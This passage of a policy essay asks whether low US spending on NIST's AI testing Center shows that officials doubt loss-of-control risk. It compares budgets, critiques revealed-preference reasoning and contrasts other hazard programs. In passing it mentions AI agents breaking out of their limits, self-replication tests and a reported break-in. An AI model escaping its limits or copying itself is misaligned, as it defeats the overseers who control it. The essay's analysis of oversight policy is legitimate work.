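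Biden's officials had incentives too. Raimondo was speaking to people who worked on AI safety. Sullivan was about to leave office and Buchanan had already left, so neither would have to face the consequences of acting on his own warning.

People asking for money also adapt their arguments to their audience. The groups that wrote to House appropriators in April 2026 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the group behind a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In their letter, the groups argued mainly from American competitiveness and public trust, and referred only to "potential risks". This doesn't mean the fund had stopped worrying about extinction, and NIST's failure to mention loss of control in its budget request likewise does not prove that its officials ignore the subject.

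Statements that bring the speaker no obvious benefit deserve more weight. Vance gained nothing by admitting that he did not know whether the government could pause. Obernolte was promoting a bill, which gave him a reason to stress the break-in, but a Republican seeking credit for supporting the Center could have talked about China instead.

### Where words and budgets agree or clash

Under Biden, the rules matched officials' warnings about loss of control better than the budget did. The 2023 executive order's reporting requirement covered tests for self-replication. The administration requested only modest funding, though its national security adviser spoke of catastrophe, and Congress refused the request.

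Trump's dismissal of the risk fits his revocation of that order and his support for the Genesis Mission. It clashes with his administration's request for the Center, which was the only program increase in NIST's 2027 budget. The two Presidents' requests for NIST's AI work were also closer than their language:

- Biden, fiscal 2025: an increase of $47.7 million
- Trump, fiscal 2027: an increase of $17.0 million
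- Ratio: $47.7 million ÷ $17.0 million = about 2.8

Biden asked for nearly three times as large an increase as Trump did, but that difference is small compared with the one between "catastrophe" and "hoax". The stated purposes of Trump's request were national security testing and the promotion of American AI, which makes it look less at odds with his posts. An official could believe everything in those posts and still want the Center to examine Chinese models and look for security flaws.

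The sharpest disagreement is between the President and his own agencies. He called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and the next month the Center and two security agencies published practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits.

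## Whether low spending shows disbelief in the risk

The gap between the President's words and his agencies' work raises the question of what the government believes. The budget seems to offer an answer:

1. A government spends heavily on dangers it believes in.
2. The US government spends little on preventing loss of control.
3. Therefore the US government does not believe in the danger.

The second premise is sound, since the Center's $10 million is below every published estimate of what its work would cost. The first premise is much weaker because it assumes that spending measures belief and that the government holds a single view.

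Lee made a numerical version of the argument in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers posted online in 2025. Lee argued that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) than on the military must think the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. The ratio compares an $800 billion military budget with about $0.1 billion for AI safety, a low estimate of worldwide spending. Lee assumed that the military danger to the United States is at most equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Under that assumption, the spending ratio implies a belief that AI has a 0.001% chance (8% ÷ 8,000) of causing such a catastrophe. The median AI expert in the surveys Lee cited put the chance at 5% to 12%.

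Lee hoped that officials would raise the budget rather than claim to be that sure. But the calculation assumes, in a footnote, that extra money reduces both dangers at a similar rate. Readers immediately criticized this assumption. One replied that officials only have to think military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals. The same reader added that in a democracy nobody has to believe even that, as long as military spending is easier to agree on.

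### Inferring beliefs from choices

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, described revealed preference analysis as economists' standard practice of inferring how people decide from the choices they make. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 for shoppers who choose among goods at different prices. It works fairly well when people know what they will get. For example, a shopper who regularly buys apples when oranges cost the same probably likes apples more.

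The method is less reliable when people are uncertain about outcomes, because their choices then depend on what they expect as well as what they want. Manski's example is the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, and many economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness.

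Manski worked out how six types of proposer would divide $12 with a player who can refuse the offer. Three types want only their own gain, and three care equally about both players' gains. Within each group, the three differ in how likely they think a low offer is to succeed. The selfish proposers would offer $3, $6 and $6, and the fair-minded ones $6, $6 and $8. Four of the six types offer half, including two selfish ones, so an observer who sees a $6 offer cannot tell whether the proposer is being fair or trying to avoid a refusal.

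Philosophers make a similar objection to the idea that choices reveal preferences. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued for abandoning the notion of revealed preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, retells the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Concluding from this that Sam likes eating wasabi would lead to wrong predictions about what she will choose to eat.

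The disbelief argument reverses this inference by working back from a choice to a belief, so it depends on assumptions about what officials want and what they think money can do. Some economists avoid the problem by defining a preference as just a pattern of choices. A defender of the disbelief argument could define belief the same way, so that a government "believes in" whatever risks it pays to prevent. The first premise would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would only repeat that spending is low.

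Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities, or for a range if they are unsure. A congressional committee could ask the same of the officials who write the Center's budget. Their answers would be less reliable than ordinary survey answers, because officials have a stake in how the public reacts, but a stated range would be better evidence of their beliefs than a budget line.

### One budget, two beliefs

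Suppose an official must decide how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion. A sensible official keeps adding money until the next dollar does no more good here than it would elsewhere. The next $1 million is worth spending if:

probability of the disaster × loss × share of the risk that the money removes > $1 million

If one official puts the probability at 1%, the expected loss is 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion, and another $1 million is worth spending only if it removes more than 0.001% of the risk. If a second official puts it at 0.001%, the figure Lee derived from the budget, the expected loss is $100 million, and another $1 million has to remove more than 1% of the risk.

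A worried official and an unworried one may also disagree about what the money can do. The worried official thinks the first $10 million will hire nearly all the qualified testers who would work for the government. The unworried official thinks any real danger would be a simple fault, which a few basic tests would mostly catch.

| | Worried official | Unworried official |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the disaster | 1% | 0.001% |
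| Expected loss | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that $1 million must remove to be worthwhile | 0.001% | 1% |
| Share that each of the first ten millions would remove | 0.01% | 2% |
| Share that the eleventh million would remove | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| Budget | $10 million | $10 million |

Two officials could both stop at $10 million even if one thought the disaster a thousand times more likely than the other did. A budget depends on at least three unknowns (the probability of the disaster, the size of the loss and the effect of more money), so the amount alone does not show how likely officials think the disaster is.

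An official's spending on protection can imply a minimum for how likely they think a disaster is, but not a maximum. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and is often far less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the control of AI agents. An official who follows the rule and spends $10 million must therefore expect a loss of at least $27 million. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, that means a probability of at least 0.00027%, or about 1 in 370,000. The minimum for loss of control is lower still, because most of the Center's $10 million pays for work on other dangers.

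The disbelief argument still has some force, because a worried official can't reasonably expect more money to achieve almost nothing. If every further million dollars removed less than 0.001% of the risk, another $1 billion would remove less than 1% of it, which is a bleak view of what testing and research can do. The larger Center that IFP proposed would cost $74 million more than the present one. An official who accepts a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss should pay for it if it removed even 0.074% of the risk, and one who also thinks that ordinary testing works has no good reason to stop at $10 million. Low spending is therefore evidence that officials don't hold both beliefs, but it doesn't show which one they reject.

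Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached a similar result with a fuller model. His starting case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, that spending could remove half of that risk, and that an American life is worth about $10 million, the government's usual figure. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for a decade. But the best amount drops to zero if spending is a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, spending nothing was best in about a third of cases, and spending at least 1% of output was best in about two-thirds.

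Growiec and Prettner reached a similar recommendation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid a risk of about 1%, and they called the present underinvestment "colossal". Both models estimate what a society should spend, and they support the complaint that the United States spends too little on AI risk, although the results depend on numbers that nobody can measure well. Explaining the low spending by disbelief would also require evidence that governments normally follow such models.

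### Other explanations for a small budget

Delays in Congress explain the flat funding in fiscal 2025 and, so far, in 2027. Fiscal 2026 is harder to excuse. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress gave NIST's research account $492 million more than the President had requested. Lawmakers put $405.3 million into community projects in that account and capped the Center at $10 million. This suggests they preferred local projects to testing AI models, as most legislatures probably would whatever they thought of the risk.

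Congress had another chance in 2026, when the House cleared the stopgap for fiscal 2027 on September 1 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face six weeks earlier. Lawmakers could have written in an exception for the Center, but they kept it at its 2026 rate. Delay cannot fully explain this, although a Congress hurrying to settle its budget before an election may not have considered the Center at all.

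Other officials may fear loss of control and still think racing ahead is safer. If Chinese laboratories would build the same systems with less care, an American lead gives more time to make them safe. Jones describes an academic version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may face its greatest danger while it is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to protect itself. Faster growth could then shorten that period.

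This belief would explain why Vance doubted that the United States could pause and why the White House resists binding rules. It does not explain a $10 million budget, because testing models doesn't slow anyone down unless the results can delay a release. IFP's $84 million would be less than 2% of the money that agencies committed to the Genesis Mission, a small expense for an official who wanted to win the race safely.

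Officials may also expect the companies to pay for safety themselves. Trump's remarks about self-policing suggest this, and his administration may go further. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The members would presumably fund it, so almost none of its spending would appear in the federal budget, even if it came to hundreds of millions of dollars. An industry-funded organization already polices Wall Street brokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether AI companies keep the promises in the September accord, ABC News reported, though an official who feared loss of control would want some way to check.

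Some people who believe in the risk have long doubted that more money would help. In a LessWrong forum discussion about why federal spending on AI safety is so low, one commenter said nobody knew how to spend more and asked what the existing money had produced. Another replied that better tests and interpretability research could easily absorb a billion dollars. A critic of Lee's letter expressed the doubt more sharply, writing that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and that the field had no concrete plans.

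Lee answered with a hypothetical in which an enemy builds drone swarms that can destroy all of a country's tanks and ships, and no tested defense works. Few generals would respond by cutting the defense budget to almost nothing. Lee also argued that if there is a 50% chance that money reduces AI risk at an ordinary rate, its expected value is at least half the ordinary value. This is a good reply to someone who is unsure whether money would help, since that uncertainty would cut the right budget by perhaps half, not by a factor of thousands. It does not, however, answer someone who is confident that money cannot solve the problem.

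The critic's complaint about plans is weaker now than in 2025, because IFP, the Federation of American Scientists and Representative Obernolte have each proposed a sum for a larger Center, and NIST has listed the 34 positions it would fill with its requested increase. In requesting that increase, the administration accepted that more money would be useful, so doubt that money would help cannot be its main reason for stopping at $10 million.

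The shortage of experts is better documented. Federal pay is far below what AI companies offer, and NIST obligated only about three-quarters of its AI appropriation in fiscal 2025. In the worked example, a worried official who expects every new post to stay empty would rationally stop early. But the government caused some of the shortage itself. The Commerce Department found a director with the right background in April 2026 and parted with him within days. In June a member of the House science committee withdrew an amendment that would have let the Center hire all the technical experts it needed. A government that badly wanted these experts could raise their pay, which brings the question back to the budget.

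A government might also rely on rules instead of money. The Biden administration fits this explanation because it required companies to report their tests while asking Congress for fairly modest sums. Trump ended that requirement without a comparable replacement, so the explanation doesn't fit his administration, at least for loss of control. His export controls and voluntary framework address hacking and foreign misuse.

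Some spending on loss of control may be secret. Unlike the other explanations, this would mean that the government is not spending little after all. The NSA and the Energy Department test models in secret, but their known assignments are hacking and nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot rule out a classified program on AI systems that escape control, though there is no public sign of one.

Congressional delay best explains the low spending in fiscal 2025 and 2027, and competition from local projects best explains it in 2026. The shortage of experts explains why NIST spent its money slowly, but not why Congress gave it so little. None of these explanations requires officials to doubt that the risk is real, although each would be stronger if some officials did.

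### How governments fund other dangers

If governments spent in proportion to their fears, the pattern should appear with other hazards. Three federal programs show something different.

| Hazard | Sign that officials took it seriously | Federal money | What seems to have set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | A 2005 law told NASA to find 90% of nearby objects 140 meters or larger by 2020 | Little at first; under $2 billion for 2015 to 2024; about $300 million in 2025 | A mission that engineers knew how to build |
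| Pandemic | In 2019 White House economists warned of losses of up to $3.8 trillion from influenza | Main preparedness grants to states: about $940 million in fiscal 2002, $675 million in fiscal 2019 | The memory of the last emergency |
| Reactor accident | Companies have needed a federal license to run a reactor since the 1950s | About $940 million for the regulator in fiscal 2024 | A licensing law, with fees that cover most of the cost |

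*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a response to Jones, uses asteroids to test whether the government spends what Jones's method recommends. Congress ordered the search for dangerous asteroids in 2005 but at first left it largely unfunded. Serious efforts to deflect one began in 2015, when NASA created a planetary defense office and started work on a spacecraft that would ram an asteroid. The spacecraft changed a harmless asteroid's path in 2022. An analysis that Chevalier cites found that NASA's planetary defense budget grew by more than 4,000% in ten years, although the odds of an impact barely changed. The budget grew because NASA had found something worth funding.

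Even the larger budget is small by the government's own standards. Chevalier estimated how much each expected life saved had cost:

- Yearly chance of a devastating impact on the United States: about 2.4 in a million
- Reduction over ten years, if NASA's work halves the risk: ½ × 2.4 × 10 = 12 in a million
- Expected lives saved: 340 million × 12 in a million = about 4,100
- Cost per life: $3 billion ÷ 4,100 = about $0.75 million

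Jones's method would justify about $7.5 million per life, ten times as much. Disbelief cannot explain the difference, because astronomers can calculate the odds and the public supports the work. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of adults wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it.

The asteroid figures also show a problem with Lee's arithmetic. NASA's planetary defense budget in 2025 was about 30 times the Center's allocation. If spending were proportional to perceived likelihood, officials would have to think a catastrophic loss of control 30 times less likely than a devastating asteroid strike, or about 1 in 12 million a year. It is not credible that this is the view of officials who published a manual for companies whose AI agents break out.

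Chevalier suggested two reasons why such budgets stay low. Ordinary people find it hard to judge very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. And a country that prevents a worldwide disaster protects everyone, so each country is tempted to let others pay. The first reason applies even more strongly to AI, because nobody can calculate the odds of losing control the way astronomers can for an asteroid impact. The second is weaker for the United States, because most of the leading laboratories are American and an escaped system would probably do damage there first.

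Pandemic preparedness is the closest thing to a controlled test, because officials stated their belief in the danger shortly before the disaster. Congress created the main preparedness grants for state and local health departments after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. By fiscal 2019 it had let them shrink by 28%, before adjusting for inflation. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published an estimate that an influenza pandemic could kill half a million Americans and cost the economy up to $3.8 trillion. Covid-19 reached the country a few months later. By Jones's figures, it killed 1.3 million Americans, and the country lost nearly 4% of its output.

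Officials had a great deal of evidence for the council's warning, including a flu pandemic only ten years earlier. They probably believed in the danger in general but did not expect it in any particular budget year. The same attitude toward AI would lead to a small budget even if officials believed in the risk.

Nuclear regulation, by contrast, has a large budget that depends little on how afraid people currently are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent about $940 million in fiscal 2024, or about $10 million for each of the country's 94 working reactors, although it also oversees nuclear materials and waste. The Center receives about $10 million to examine the whole American AI industry. Companies need the commission's license to run a reactor, so the commission needs staff to review applications, and by law it recovers most of its costs from the companies.

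In May 2025 Trump ordered an overhaul of the commission, which he considered too risk-averse. His order left the licensing law and the fees in place, so the commission can keep most of its budget even under a President who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The fees in the Great American AI Act draft would move the Center toward the same kind of funding. If Congress passed them, the Center's spending could rise many times over even if no official became more worried about AI.

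### Measures that cost almost nothing

Measures that need little money are better evidence than spending of whether officials believe in the risk, because officials who drop them cannot blame the cost. On his first day back in office, Trump ended the requirement that AI companies report tests for self-replication, which saved the government almost nothing.

The two officials in the worked example would treat such a duty differently. Suppose ten companies each spend $3 million a year preparing their reports, so the duty costs the economy $30 million a year. The worried official should keep it if the reports remove more than 0.03% of the risk, and the unworried official only if they remove more than 30%. Early warning that a model can copy itself might well remove 0.03% of the risk but could hardly remove 30%. Both officials chose the same budget because a budget is adjustable, and each could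 stop when more money no longer seemed worthwhile. A reporting duty is mostly a yes-or-no choice, so it distinguishes the two officials better.

But even free measures have political drawbacks. A reporting duty annoys an industry that the President wants on his side. Keeping it would have meant keeping part of an order that he had campaigned against, and some of his advisers thought that any burden would help China. If the worried official valued avoiding these drawbacks at $1 billion, the reports would have to remove more than 1% of the risk to be worth keeping, and dropping them could again be reasonable.

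The objection is correct, but anyone who makes it is no longer arguing that the government lacked money or staff, only that officials valued good relations with industry more than the protection. That preference does not prove that they disbelieved in the risk, because it reflects their priorities rather than their estimate of its probability. It does show how large the danger would have to look before these officials would strain those relations.

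The first-day revocation is also weaker evidence than it appears. Trump cancelled Biden's entire order, which covered many subjects besides frontier models, and the self-replication clause may have played no part in his decision. His inaction since July 2026 is stronger evidence. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he could have restored that one duty under his own name at negligible cost to the government, but the October practices are only voluntary.

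The Center's list of duties is a second case. When the Commerce Department revised the list in autumn 2026, it could have added the three words "loss of control" to the examples of "demonstrable risks," but it did not. The staff may have had authority only to change the vocabulary. Even so, no official senior enough to add the words thought it worth doing.

The Center's silence about named models is harder to interpret. Publishing a finished report costs little, but it can reveal weaknesses that attackers would use, and companies that share unreleased models may insist on confidentiality. Officials who took the danger seriously might have stopped publishing for either reason.

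Adopting an inexpensive measure is weaker evidence of what officials believe about the risk than dropping one. A person who thinks a disaster very unlikely will still accept a free precaution, so the alert channel with China and the October practices are consistent with either slight or serious concern. Dropping a free precaution requires a reason. The Biden administration imposed the 2023 duty against some resistance from industry, which is good evidence that at least some of its officials believed in the danger.

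### Whose belief

The argument that low spending shows disbelief also treats the government as if it held a single belief, but many people decide a budget. Suppose three committee members vote on an increase for the Center, and each supports it only if they believe that the risk is serious and that money would reduce it. The increase could fail even if two of them think the risk is serious, because one of those two may doubt that money would reduce it.

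| | Is the risk serious? | Would money reduce it? | Vote on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the committee believes in the risk and most believes that money would help, but the increase fails by two votes to one. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Someone who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that most of the committee did not believe in the risk.

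Disbelief in the risk is an unlikely reason for the Biden administration's fairly small budget requests. Its executive order required reports on self-replication, and its 2024 memorandum directed the Center to test whether AI could build dangerous AI. The Center was also only months old when the first request went to Congress, and a new office can spend only a limited amount.

The Trump administration has no single view of the risk. The President called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, his Treasury secretary promoted the alert channel, and his Commerce Department asked Congress to more than double the Center's budget. The administration dropped measures that cost little, which suggests that loss of control is a low priority for the President. Those decisions are weaker evidence about the views of Commerce officials, who had to defend their request to the White House budget office before Congress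 saw it.

Congress rarely votes on the question by itself. The 397 representatives who passed the fiscal 2026 bill were also voting on the FBI and NASA, and most of them may never have read the sentence that capped the Center's funding. They were not simply following the President either, since Congress largely preserved the research budgets he had proposed to cut, as ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, noted. The closest Congress came to a direct vote on the Center was when the House science committee approved the June bill 29–0, which would have doubled the $10 million. The members who know the subject best therefore favor more money, but a different committee has the power to provide it.

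The agencies also differ. DARPA told researchers to assume that an AI agent may be untrustworthy, while NIST left that possibility out of its budget request. Control of the Center is divided too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarizing an article in The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. According to the same article, Lutnick had invited Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the Center with him about six months earlier. By the time Congress asked in August why the Center had stopped publishing its results, as many as three senior officials may have had a say in that decision, and none of them has publicly explained it.
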